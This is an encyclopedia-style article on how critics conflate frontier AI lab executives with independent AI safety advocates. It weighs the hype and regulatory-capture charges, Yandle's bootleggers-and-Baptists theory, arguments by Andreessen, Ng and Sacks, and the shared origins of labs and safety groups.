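# Conflation of frontier AI company executives with independent AI safety advocates

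## The two groups and the accusation that joins them

Two groups warn publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Lab executives lead or founded frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable AI models. Independent advocates campaign, do research or lobby on the dangers of AI from outside the labs, and many want governments to halt the labs' work. Critics who doubt the warnings often treat both groups as one camp with a single interest, so they count reasons to distrust a chief executive against the advocates too.

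One example of the accusation followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, on 8 September 2026. That day he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task.) His thread drew more than 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Within days, the four technology investors who host the podcast All-In spent much of an episode portraying the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, according to Basu (2026), *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. The main accuser among them was David Sacks, who had run AI policy in Donald Trump's White House until March. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* reported that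 Sacks listed some of the first people to spread the thread, including Nathan Calvin of Encode and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, two groups that want stricter AI law. He also named Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety groups and invested early in Anthropic. The argument depends mostly on Tallinn, the only person on that list with a financial tie to a lab.

Some of this holds up. Sacks said that an acquaintance had seen the Wall Street Journal's story on the resignation online 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Nobody can check that now because the newspaper has updated the article, but an advance briefing seems likely enough and would be ordinary practice. The Silicon Valley publication Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm had worked with Coxon on media appearances, although he had told Fox News that he had no such help. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky,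 one of the best-known advocates, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who sharply criticizes talk about extinction. So there is decent evidence that advocates helped Coxon, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's management did, and his complaint was against Anthropic. Even amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter essay that takes Sacks's side, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

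Sacks has interests of his own. He co-chairs the president's science council and, as Basu reported, has endorsed a midterm election operation of more than $100 million that aims to punish candidates who favour tougher AI regulation. Other writers treat the two groups as one without giving any of the detail he does. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* describes one network of "high profile technology founders, employees, and activists" that wants to control who may build AI. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* also combines them, in passing and without hostility, when it calls Anthropic's chief executive "one of the leading AI safety advocates".

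### Lab executives

The executives who matter most here are Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic; Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014; Elon Musk, founder of xAI; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Most people in such posts own a large stake in the company, and these stakes are worth a great deal of money. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing in September 2026 that, L'ADN wrote, could value it at more than $2 trillion. Altman is harder to classify because he told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, though his standing plainly depends on how well the company does.

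Their stated views differ from one another, and some have changed. In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in The Obsolete Newsletter that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said on record that AI could lead to human extinction, and that Musk had been saying so for over a decade. Zuckerberg had not joined them. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then said in November 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct.

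Amodei usually discusses AI's promise and its dangers together. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that AI would help cure cancer and then spoke of "immense and grave risks". On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's resignation, he called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, without a full halt. Altman and Musk supported him, while Zuckerberg argued against a broad slowdown. Amodei also asked for outside evaluators inside the labs, but he did not offer to take Anthropic out of the AI race.

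### Independent advocates

Advocates are "independent" only in the sense that they hold no post in a lab, and they can still depend on a donor, a friend or a former employer. Their organisations range from street protest groups to research institutes, and they ask the labs for quite different things.

| Group | What it is | What it wants from the labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | International protest group | A halt, under an international treaty, to training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
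| Stop AI | Civil disobedience group in the San Francisco Bay Area | A permanent end to work on superintelligence |
| Stop the AI Race | Protest group in San Francisco | A pause until stronger safeguards and international rules exist |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research nonprofit in Berkeley | An end to the race to superintelligence |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and policy nonprofit in San Francisco | Treatment of extinction risk as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war |
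| Encode | US policy nonprofit that young people founded | Openness about safety practices, and protection for employees who report dangers |
| ControlAI | Campaigning nonprofit in London | Acceptance of a legal ban on developing superintelligence |

PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are groups of pause activists, who demand a halt to training more capable AI, usually by law or treaty. There are few of them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes PauseAI as the largest international group campaigning on the issue and says around 300 people attended its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported dozens of people at the Stop the AI Race march on 17 September. They marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and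 then to City Hall, and asked employees of both companies to quit. About five days earlier, All-In's hosts had told their audience that an Anthropic investor was behind a coordinated doomer campaign.

MIRI is the oldest of the nonprofits. Yudkowsky, its founder, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the accusation on the book's website, under the heading *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They write that they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei against his push to make AI systems ever larger. This is their own account of private conversations, but it fits what they have argued in public.

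Encode asks for much less, and its demands are closer to what one lab, Anthropic, will accept. It worked to pass California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency and whistleblower protection for AI developers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "Baptists and bootleggers" for alliances of moralists and profit-seekers who support the same rule, and Sacks's allies would call Encode the Baptist and Anthropic the bootlegger.

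The two most prominent of the academics are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Both signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites them as proof that people with no company behind them worry as much as executives do, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That needs correcting for Hinton, who worked at Google for a decade and left in 2023 to speak freely. Bengio stayed at his university in Montreal.

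Alexander also cites broader evidence, a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, so the true share is uncertain, but a figure that high is hard to explain as the result of a scheme run by a few executives.

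### People who belong to neither group

Lab employees receive a salary and often shares from a lab, but they do not set its course, and some of them criticise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly endorsed Coxon's warning within two hours and stayed in his job. Coxon became an independent advocate, by the definition above, on the evening he resigned, and he gave up shares that would have vested two months later. But he had learned everything he knew about Anthropic as its employee.

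Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities. Some take payment from labs, and others, like the nonprofit METR, rely on labs for access to unreleased models. People also move between labs and evaluators. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reported that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in late summer 2026. Amodei's pacing proposal would give evaluators continuous access to the labs, so their independence matters in practice. Dossier dismisses the evaluators as "likeminded members of the San Francisco AI safety gang".

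Some donors hold lab shares. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, took part. Such donors can gain from a lab's success while paying for campaigns to restrain it. Neither "executive" nor "advocate" describes them well, and critics are right to ask about them.

### What the critics allege

The warnings are mostly about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. In Lovely's summary, the usual reasoning is that a system able to rival humans in every area could keep improving itself until it could overpower humanity. People who accept this reasoning give very different estimates of the risk. Hubinger says more than 10% within the next decade. Hinton has said between 10% and 50%, without a date, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now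 runs the AI Futures Project, about 80%. Job losses, disinformation and AI-assisted cyberattacks are separate dangers, and a person can take them seriously while thinking extinction far-fetched.

A motive argument discounts a claim because of what the speaker gains if people believe it. Sacks made one in May 2025 about Amodei's warnings on jobs and biological weapons. He granted that loss of control and widespread job loss were legitimate worries, but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. He then said, "The question is why? I think that there is an agenda here". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprints the remarks with approval. Only the claim about an agenda is a motive argument, and it is separate from the claim about evidence.

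Two versions of the argument recur. The hype charge is that warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful the product is. Alexander, who rejects it, summarises it as the claim that an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough for your business workflow. The capture charge is that warnings are meant to produce rules that protect established companies from competitors. It is named after regulatory capture, the process by which an industry comes to shape its own regulation in its favour. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the attack and judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern.

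Critics can distrust an AI company's call for regulation without doubting that its executive is sincere. On 14 September 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that labs begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a trojan horse", in a clip that Rupar (2026) posted. The same week, in remarks published in The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*, he said everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest and that "It's not about regulatory capture".

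Critics also disagree about who is using whom. Those who make the capture charge say a company profits from the alarm that activists raise. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, gives nearly the opposite account, in which Coxon held his beliefs before he worked at a lab and went public with the help of an activist network. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks Coxon is sincere. If Goertzel is right about the network, the activists were acting on their convictions and Anthropic was their target.

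### Why the confusion is recent

Before 2015 few people could have made the accusation, because those who warned about AI mostly did not build it. Yudkowsky's institute was founded in 2000 and relied on donations. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when, as Alexander points out, Amodei had no job in technology. Companies that invested in AI tended to want less of this talk. Lovely, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, recounts that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg feared lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were about to do harm. DeepMind was the exception. Shane Legg, who co-founded it in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

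Altman and Musk, who had both called AI a threat to humanity, co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 to build it. Amodei joined them in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. After 2015, some of the most quotable warnings came from people running AI companies, and in 2023 executives and advocates signed the same open letters. Newspaper readers new to the subject that year had little reason to suspect that some of the signatories had tried to talk others out of founding their companies.

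Sacks's argument works only if Anthropic's interest in its own share price also influences people such as a lawyer at Encode, and he proposes Tallinn's money as the link. Anthropic's motive would count against the advocates if they shared in the gain or took direction from people who did. If neither is true, an executive's reasons for exaggerating are not evidence of whether a protester is exaggerating. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that motives have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. They are right about the machines themselves, but most listeners cannot judge the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe. For those listeners, incentives are part of the evidence, as long as they are the speaker's own.

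## How the hype charge and the capture charge work

Both charges claim that warnings about AI lead to profit, but the critics who make them seldom explain how. A warning has much the same effect whoever gives it, but other steps in the argument depend on the speaker, so a charge that fits Amodei well can fail against a protester outside his office.

### The hype charge

In full, the hype charge has three premises and a conclusion:

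1. Warnings of catastrophe persuade people that AI products are powerful, and this brings in customers and investors.
2. The speaker profits from those customers and investors.
3. The speaker gives the warning for the sake of that profit, and would give it even if there were no danger.
4. Therefore the warning is no evidence of danger.

An older criticism resembles the first premise but does not depend on profit. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. In a post recommending the essay, LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained criti-hype as work that magnifies a new technology's imagined dangers and feeds on the hype of its promoters. On this view the critics are at fault, because an academic or journalist who accepts a company's claims about its product, but treats them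 as cause for dread instead of hope, gives the company free publicity.

Vice's podcast episode on the essay, titled *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, shifted the blame toward sellers and added the profit motive. Its makers admitted that their own technology desk was fond of criti-hype, but they also described tales of ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

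A pause activist can engage in criti-hype even if she earns no money from AI. If she cites a lab's announcement about how capable its next model will be, she may be repeating marketing, and her listeners should ask whether anyone outside the lab has checked the claim. But this criticism applies only to her evidence. It does not affect arguments that don't rely on the labs' claims, such as those Yudkowsky was making before any of today's frontier labs existed.

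Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote "Doomsaying is great marketing" in Undark in 2023. He was responding to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which hundreds of academics and others had signed along with technology executives. Calo thought most of the signatories were sincere and counted some of them as friends, but he asked why people who build and profit from AI were leading the call. He offered two reasons. One was that talking about a far-off threat costs a company less than fixing present harms, such as biased systems and lost jobs. The other was that a technology able to end humanity must be important, so businesses and governments will fear being left behind without it.

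Neither reason applies easily to a pause activist. Calo expected that "mitigating" extinction risk would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly computer science departments, which are cheap for the companies. A treaty that halts the training of their best models would cost them far more than fixing a biased hiring tool. His second reason does cover some people outside the companies, because he applies it to AI scientists in general, who gain standing if the public thinks their field could decide the fate of humanity. That suspicion could apply to Bengio, but not to a protester with no background in AI.

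The first premise is also less secure than it looks, because fear can drive business away. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on the All-In podcast that Amodei was souring the public on AI, and that the bad feeling was feeding opposition to data centres. Kahn reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks co-hosts that podcast and accuses Amodei on it of profiting from fear. Sacks and Baker could both be right if the alarm hurts the industry as a whole and helps Anthropic within it, but then the critic has to explain why Anthropic gains more than it loses.

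Kayser-Bril makes a variant of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that scrutinises automated decision-making. In his account, tobacco companies fought regulation by demanding more research into present harm, while AI executives fight it by drawing attention to future harm. His evidence is mostly timing. Official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating warnings of extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. That sequence is consistent with his explanation, but also with politicians having been alarmed by ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022.

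Kayser-Bril also says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the extinction statement. They signed it, but a nonprofit published it. Crediting it to the executives makes an advocates' document look like an industry one.

### The capture charge

The theory behind the capture charge came from the economist Bruce Yandle, who joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it. He also found that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, attributes this to industry's desire for protection from competition, which a rule that seems to serve the public can provide.

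Yandle's example was Sunday closing laws, though writers often retell it as a story about Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists lobby for the closing laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support them because legal bars and liquor stores close for a day, so customers buy from bootleggers instead. Regulators like the laws too because they are easy to administer. Yandle did not claim that the Baptists and bootleggers had met or that the Baptists were insincere, and he did not say whether the Baptists were right about drinking.

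Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. Warnings of catastrophe lead governments to regulate AI developers.
2. The rules burden new and smaller developers more than established labs.
3. The speaker profits when competitors are held back.
4. The speaker gives the warning for the sake of that profit.
5. Therefore the warning is no evidence of danger.

The second premise has good support as a generalisation. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recalls that Zuckerberg conceded it in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. He said a larger company like his "inherently just has the resources" to comply, while a smaller one just starting out might struggle. An opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), argues that an AI audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company, so a large company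 absorbs it easily and a start-up may not. The column contrasts this with legal liability, which grows with the damage a product does, and notes that Amodei's proposals leave liability out.

But a legislature can write a law that spares small companies. Amodei said in August 2026, as Kahn reported, that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. These exemptions largely answer the complaint about start-ups. They do less for a company above the threshold but behind the leaders, and Townhall names Meta as the competitor with most to lose.

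The table applies the premises of both charges to a lab executive and to a pause activist.

| Premise | Lab executive | Pause activist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hype:** warnings bring AI companies customers and investors | Plausible, though fear also costs them business | Plausible, but the labs get the customers |
| **Hype:** the speaker profits from this | Yes | No |
| **Hype:** the speaker warns for the sake of the profit | Possible, and hard to prove | No, because there is no such profit |
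| **Capture:** warnings lead to regulation | Sometimes | Sometimes, and she intends it |
| **Capture:** the rules burden smaller developers more | Depends on the rule; exemptions weaken the claim | Unlikely for a halt, which stops the leading labs first |
| **Capture:** the speaker profits when competitors fall behind | Yes, if the lab is among the leaders | No |
| **Capture:** the speaker warns for the sake of the profit | Possible, and hard to prove | No, because there is no such profit |

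An activist may still gain attention, donations or a salary from raising alarm. These incentives are real, but they do not come from selling AI or shutting out a competitor, so a critic who relies on them is making a different argument from the hype or capture charge. The next example depends on confusing these arguments.

### Where Andreessen merges the two groups

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) brought Yandle's theory into the AI debate. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Later that June, he told the Stratechery podcast that he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels (Shin, 2023).

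He begins by separating the two groups. The Baptists are true believers in AI risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The Bootleggers are chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation creates a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and from open-source competitors, who publish their models for anyone to use. If he had stopped there, his essay would have been a fair application of Yandle, and the capture charge would have covered only the executives.

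Andreessen merges the two groups in the next paragraph. "A cynic would suggest", he writes, that some of the apparent Baptists are Bootleggers too, namely those whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay to attack AI. He adds that anyone who draws a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger. This widens the term from people who profit because a law removes their competitors to include people who earn a living by arguing for the law. The original definition does not cover a campaigner, because her salary does not rise when an AI start-up fails.

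The wider definition covers too many people to be useful. It would count a road safety charity's staff as bootleggers when they argue for seat belts. It would also include Andreessen, who argues for leaving AI companies unregulated and whose firm earns money by backing them. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs made this point in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay. Jacobs also followed one of the links Andreessen gave as proof that institutions pay people to attack AI. It led to a report by Stanford researchers who, according to Jacobs, found many benefits along with some causes for concern.

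A salary does matter a little. Someone who makes a living by warning about AI has a reason not to change her mind in public, and an organisation that depends on donors has a reason not to say the danger has passed. But people also take such jobs because they were already worried, which Andreessen does not consider.

He then drops the cynic's suggestion and again treats the believers as honest. He says Bootleggers tend to win, and he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US banking reform that followed the financial crisis. In his account, reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. He argues that the Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are genuine, and even when they are right.

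Andreessen then concedes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and says we should consider the arguments of both groups on their merits. He offers two arguments about extinction. The first is that AI is mathematics and code, with no goals and no more life than a toaster, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a category error. The second is that people who believe in the risk cannot name an observation that would prove them wrong. Someone who fears AI can answer both without mentioning anyone's income. Jacobs says that Andreessen never addresses the question, which is too harsh, although Andreessen does give more space to motives than to these two arguments.

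He then returns to the believers' motives, which he says he would "normally not do", because he considers their position so unscientific and extreme. He gives three explanations. The first is vanity. He quotes John von Neumann's jibe that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin, and applies it to "the Baptists who are actually building and funding AI". This is a form of the hype charge, and in making it he places people who build AI in the group he had defined as honest believers. The second is money. He writes that "some of the Baptists are actually Bootleggers", an idea he had earlier attributed to a cynic, and applies it to a whole profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who, he says, "are paid to be doomers". The third is that AI risk has become a cult whose members have worked themselves into a frenzy.

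The cult explanation fits badly with the money explanation. People in a frenzy mean what they say, and if they would give the warning unpaid, their salary does not explain it. He could be describing different people, but he does not say which explanation applies to whom. He calls the believers vain, bought and fanatical, and a reader can easily forget that a few pages earlier he described them as people who would pass a polygraph.

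### Ng's list and Sacks's accusation

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI education company, is more careful. In a Halloween letter of 2024, published as The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he listed incentives for "some AI scientists and developers" to spread fear:

- Companies that train large models want governments to burden their competitors, including those who release open models.
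- Some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to impress investors.
- Alarm is a cheap way to get attention for a person or a company.
- Alarm lets a company present itself as the safe alternative, or a legislator present himself as the one who will protect the public.
- New rules create customers for anyone selling help with compliance.

Ng puts companies and legislators in one list, but he does not mention nonprofits by name. The closest he comes is in the last item, where he points to a conflict of interest involving an unnamed prominent backer of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Pause activists fit only the item about attention. Ng also describes two psychological habits that could affect anyone. People whose mild warnings win praise tend to make stronger ones, and people who have taken a public position feel obliged to stay consistent with it. These are fair reasons to check whether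 an activist has kept up with the evidence, and they apply equally to someone who won an audience by mocking the warnings.

Ng then qualifies his argument, writing that any one person's motives are hard to guess. In policy debates he therefore prefers to argue about effects, such as whether a rule would stifle open-source AI. Andreessen had also promised to consider arguments on their merits, but he went on to accuse a whole profession, which Ng does not do.

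David Sacks, by contrast, named Anthropic when he made his accusation of regulatory capture. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he made it on 14 October 2025 in reply to a post by Clark. He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had supported California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the transparency it wanted to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

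SB 53 is weak evidence of capture. A law that shields established labs should appeal to several of them, but Anthropic's rivals withheld support, and OpenAI did not say it could "live with it" until after it passed. Sacks could reply that the law might favour Anthropic over OpenAI if Anthropic already published most of what it requires. His phrase "principally responsible" is harder to defend, because it credits Anthropic with the work of Encode and other advocates.

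Sacks's complaint in August 2026 was narrower. He said Amodei and Hassabis were behind a plan for a "FINRA for AI". FINRA is the body through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks thought the self-regulation was cover for a government agency that would test and approve models before release. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In an explanation reprinted by Freedom Bunker, he said models would wait in line and China would win. A few days after Kahn's article appeared, Sacks told All-In's listeners that voluntary standards would become compulsory and disadvantage open models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

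Kahn objected that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they all must follow food safety rules. He granted that economies of scale make compliance easier for big chains and that those chains have lobbyists, but he thought the public was better off with the rules. The comparison works against the claim that any regulation kills competition. It is weaker against Sacks's particular fear, because most restaurants do not have to wait for a federal agency to approve each new dish.

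The August complaint is about executives and their plan, and it gives no reason to doubt activists. Sacks did not extend it to them until September, when he applied it first to activists who had spread Coxon's thread and then to METR. He called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted.

### Conspiracy, alliance or dupes

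Critics who link the two groups can mean three quite different things, and they often move between them without saying so.

Some allege a single conspiracy in which executives and activists work under common direction. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan blog post from December, comes close to this claim when it calls the AI safety industry "a creature of Amodei and his associates". But Yudkowsky founded his institute 21 years before Anthropic existed. Townhall's column points instead to money, saying that the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement to regulate it. Some early investors do fund such groups, but shared funding does not prove that executives and activists share a plan.

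Others allege an alliance of convenience, in which each side wants the same rule for its own reasons and knows what the other is getting. Anthropic and Encode may have had such an alliance on SB 53. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015) lists the four forms that Yandle later worked out with the present-day economist Adam Smith. Bootleggers may borrow Baptist language, the two groups may pursue the same goal separately, bootleggers may support the Baptists, or a government may lead a coalition of both. Sacks's August complaint is closest to the first form, which requires no activists. In an alliance, the activist's belief is still her own, and the rule the two sides agreed on is the thing to examine.

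The remaining possibility is that the activists are useful dupes who sincerely campaign for safety while the labs benefit, as in Andreessen's Dodd-Frank story. Kayser-Bril also thinks it more likely that executives saw the power of the extinction story and pushed ahead with it than that they agreed on it at a secret meeting. If this is right, activists should worry that a campaign for a halt will end in a licensing scheme that the largest labs can accept. But that worry is about tactics, and Andreessen himself allows that dupes can be right about the danger.

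## How lab leaders and their critics came to look like one camp

Critics can treat lab executives and AI safety advocates as one camp partly because many people in both groups came from the same small circle. In the early 2010s they read the same few writers, knew one another and agreed that a machine much smarter than people might cause human extinction. Some concluded that nobody should build such a machine until people knew how to control it, while others concluded that someone careful should build it first. The disagreement stayed friendly for years, and people outside the circle had little reason to notice it.

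### A common origin

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he started DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through Yudkowsky. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought concern about advanced AI to a wider public with *Superintelligence*, a dense book that still became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

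Few people worked on the problem full time. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated the yearly budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, was about ten times either budget.

In 2015 Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which contains his line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He wanted companies to show regulators their progress periodically, and he hoped the rules would slow down the bad actors and speed up the good ones.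 He thanked the people who had read his drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who like Altman would later lead an AI lab. Another was Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of MIRI, the oldest AI safety advocacy institute.

OpenAI did not exist when Altman wrote those posts, so he could not have written them to protect it from competitors. But he was soon planning it. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He added that the project would support all regulation. A month later he suggested holding back a letter in favour of regulation until the new lab was under way. These emails, which came out in a later lawsuit between the two men, show that Altman was already thinking about how a call for regulation would fit with the launch of a company. They don't show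 that he doubted the danger, which he gave as his reason for starting the lab.

Advocates criticised OpenAI as soon as it launched in December 2015. Musk and Altman had said they wanted to spread AI as widely as possible, and Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?*, which the Future of Life Institute reposted. He compared the plan to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. In January 2016 someone sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed. So the founders took the criticism seriously, although secrecy also suited a lab that would later sell a product.

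Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left to start what they described as a more safety-conscious lab.

### The fossil fuel comparison

Alexander described the result in a 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to a "broader fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace would work on "fossil fuel safety", and everyone would go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked this way. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and safety advocates kept founding and investing in AI companies.

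Alexander counted himself a member of this community. He was answering readers who had asked why it did not fight the companies, and he gave several reasons:

- A shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies capable of shame, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would then take the lead, or China would.
- The labs paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and advocates could lose both.
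- The movement needed to recruit AI researchers, who would resent people trying to shut down their field.
- Friendly companies might help to draft regulation.

He called this an alliance and thought the argument for "betraying" it was slim. He also imagined the kind of deal that the capture charge alleges, a rule that would let only three big companies research human-level AI and make them go slowly. It would satisfy the worried researchers and "delight the three big tech companies". As a sort of libertarian, he hated the idea, but he said he would go along with it.

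This very frank passage helps the critics' case because it shows that at least one influential advocate saw who would profit from such a rule and was willing to accept that. But Alexander was thinking aloud about an agreement that nobody had made. He also wrote that when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they said they thought somebody else was working on it, or that it might be a secret.

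The comparison with Exxon is also loose because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said that fear of badly built AI was a reason to build it themselves, while Exxon was not founded out of fear of climate change. That fear makes the closeness between the founders and their critics easier to explain, but it also makes the founders' decision to build AI look stranger to anyone who shares the fear.

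On 3 February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reprinted the post, which credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman meant this as praise and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

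Yudkowsky had spent more than two decades trying to prevent the outcome that Altman was thanking him for bringing closer. In a 2023 TIME profile, Will Henshall wrote that Yudkowsky had given up on making AI safe in time and now spent his days urging people not to build it. Altman is probably right about the influence, since Thiel's money did reach DeepMind in that way. But Yudkowsky could not control what readers did with his warnings. His part in the labs' origins is a reason to doubt his judgement about publicity, but it doesn't show whether he profits from the labs.

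### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI. By 5 May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, MIRI's Nate Soares and three researchers at DeepMind.

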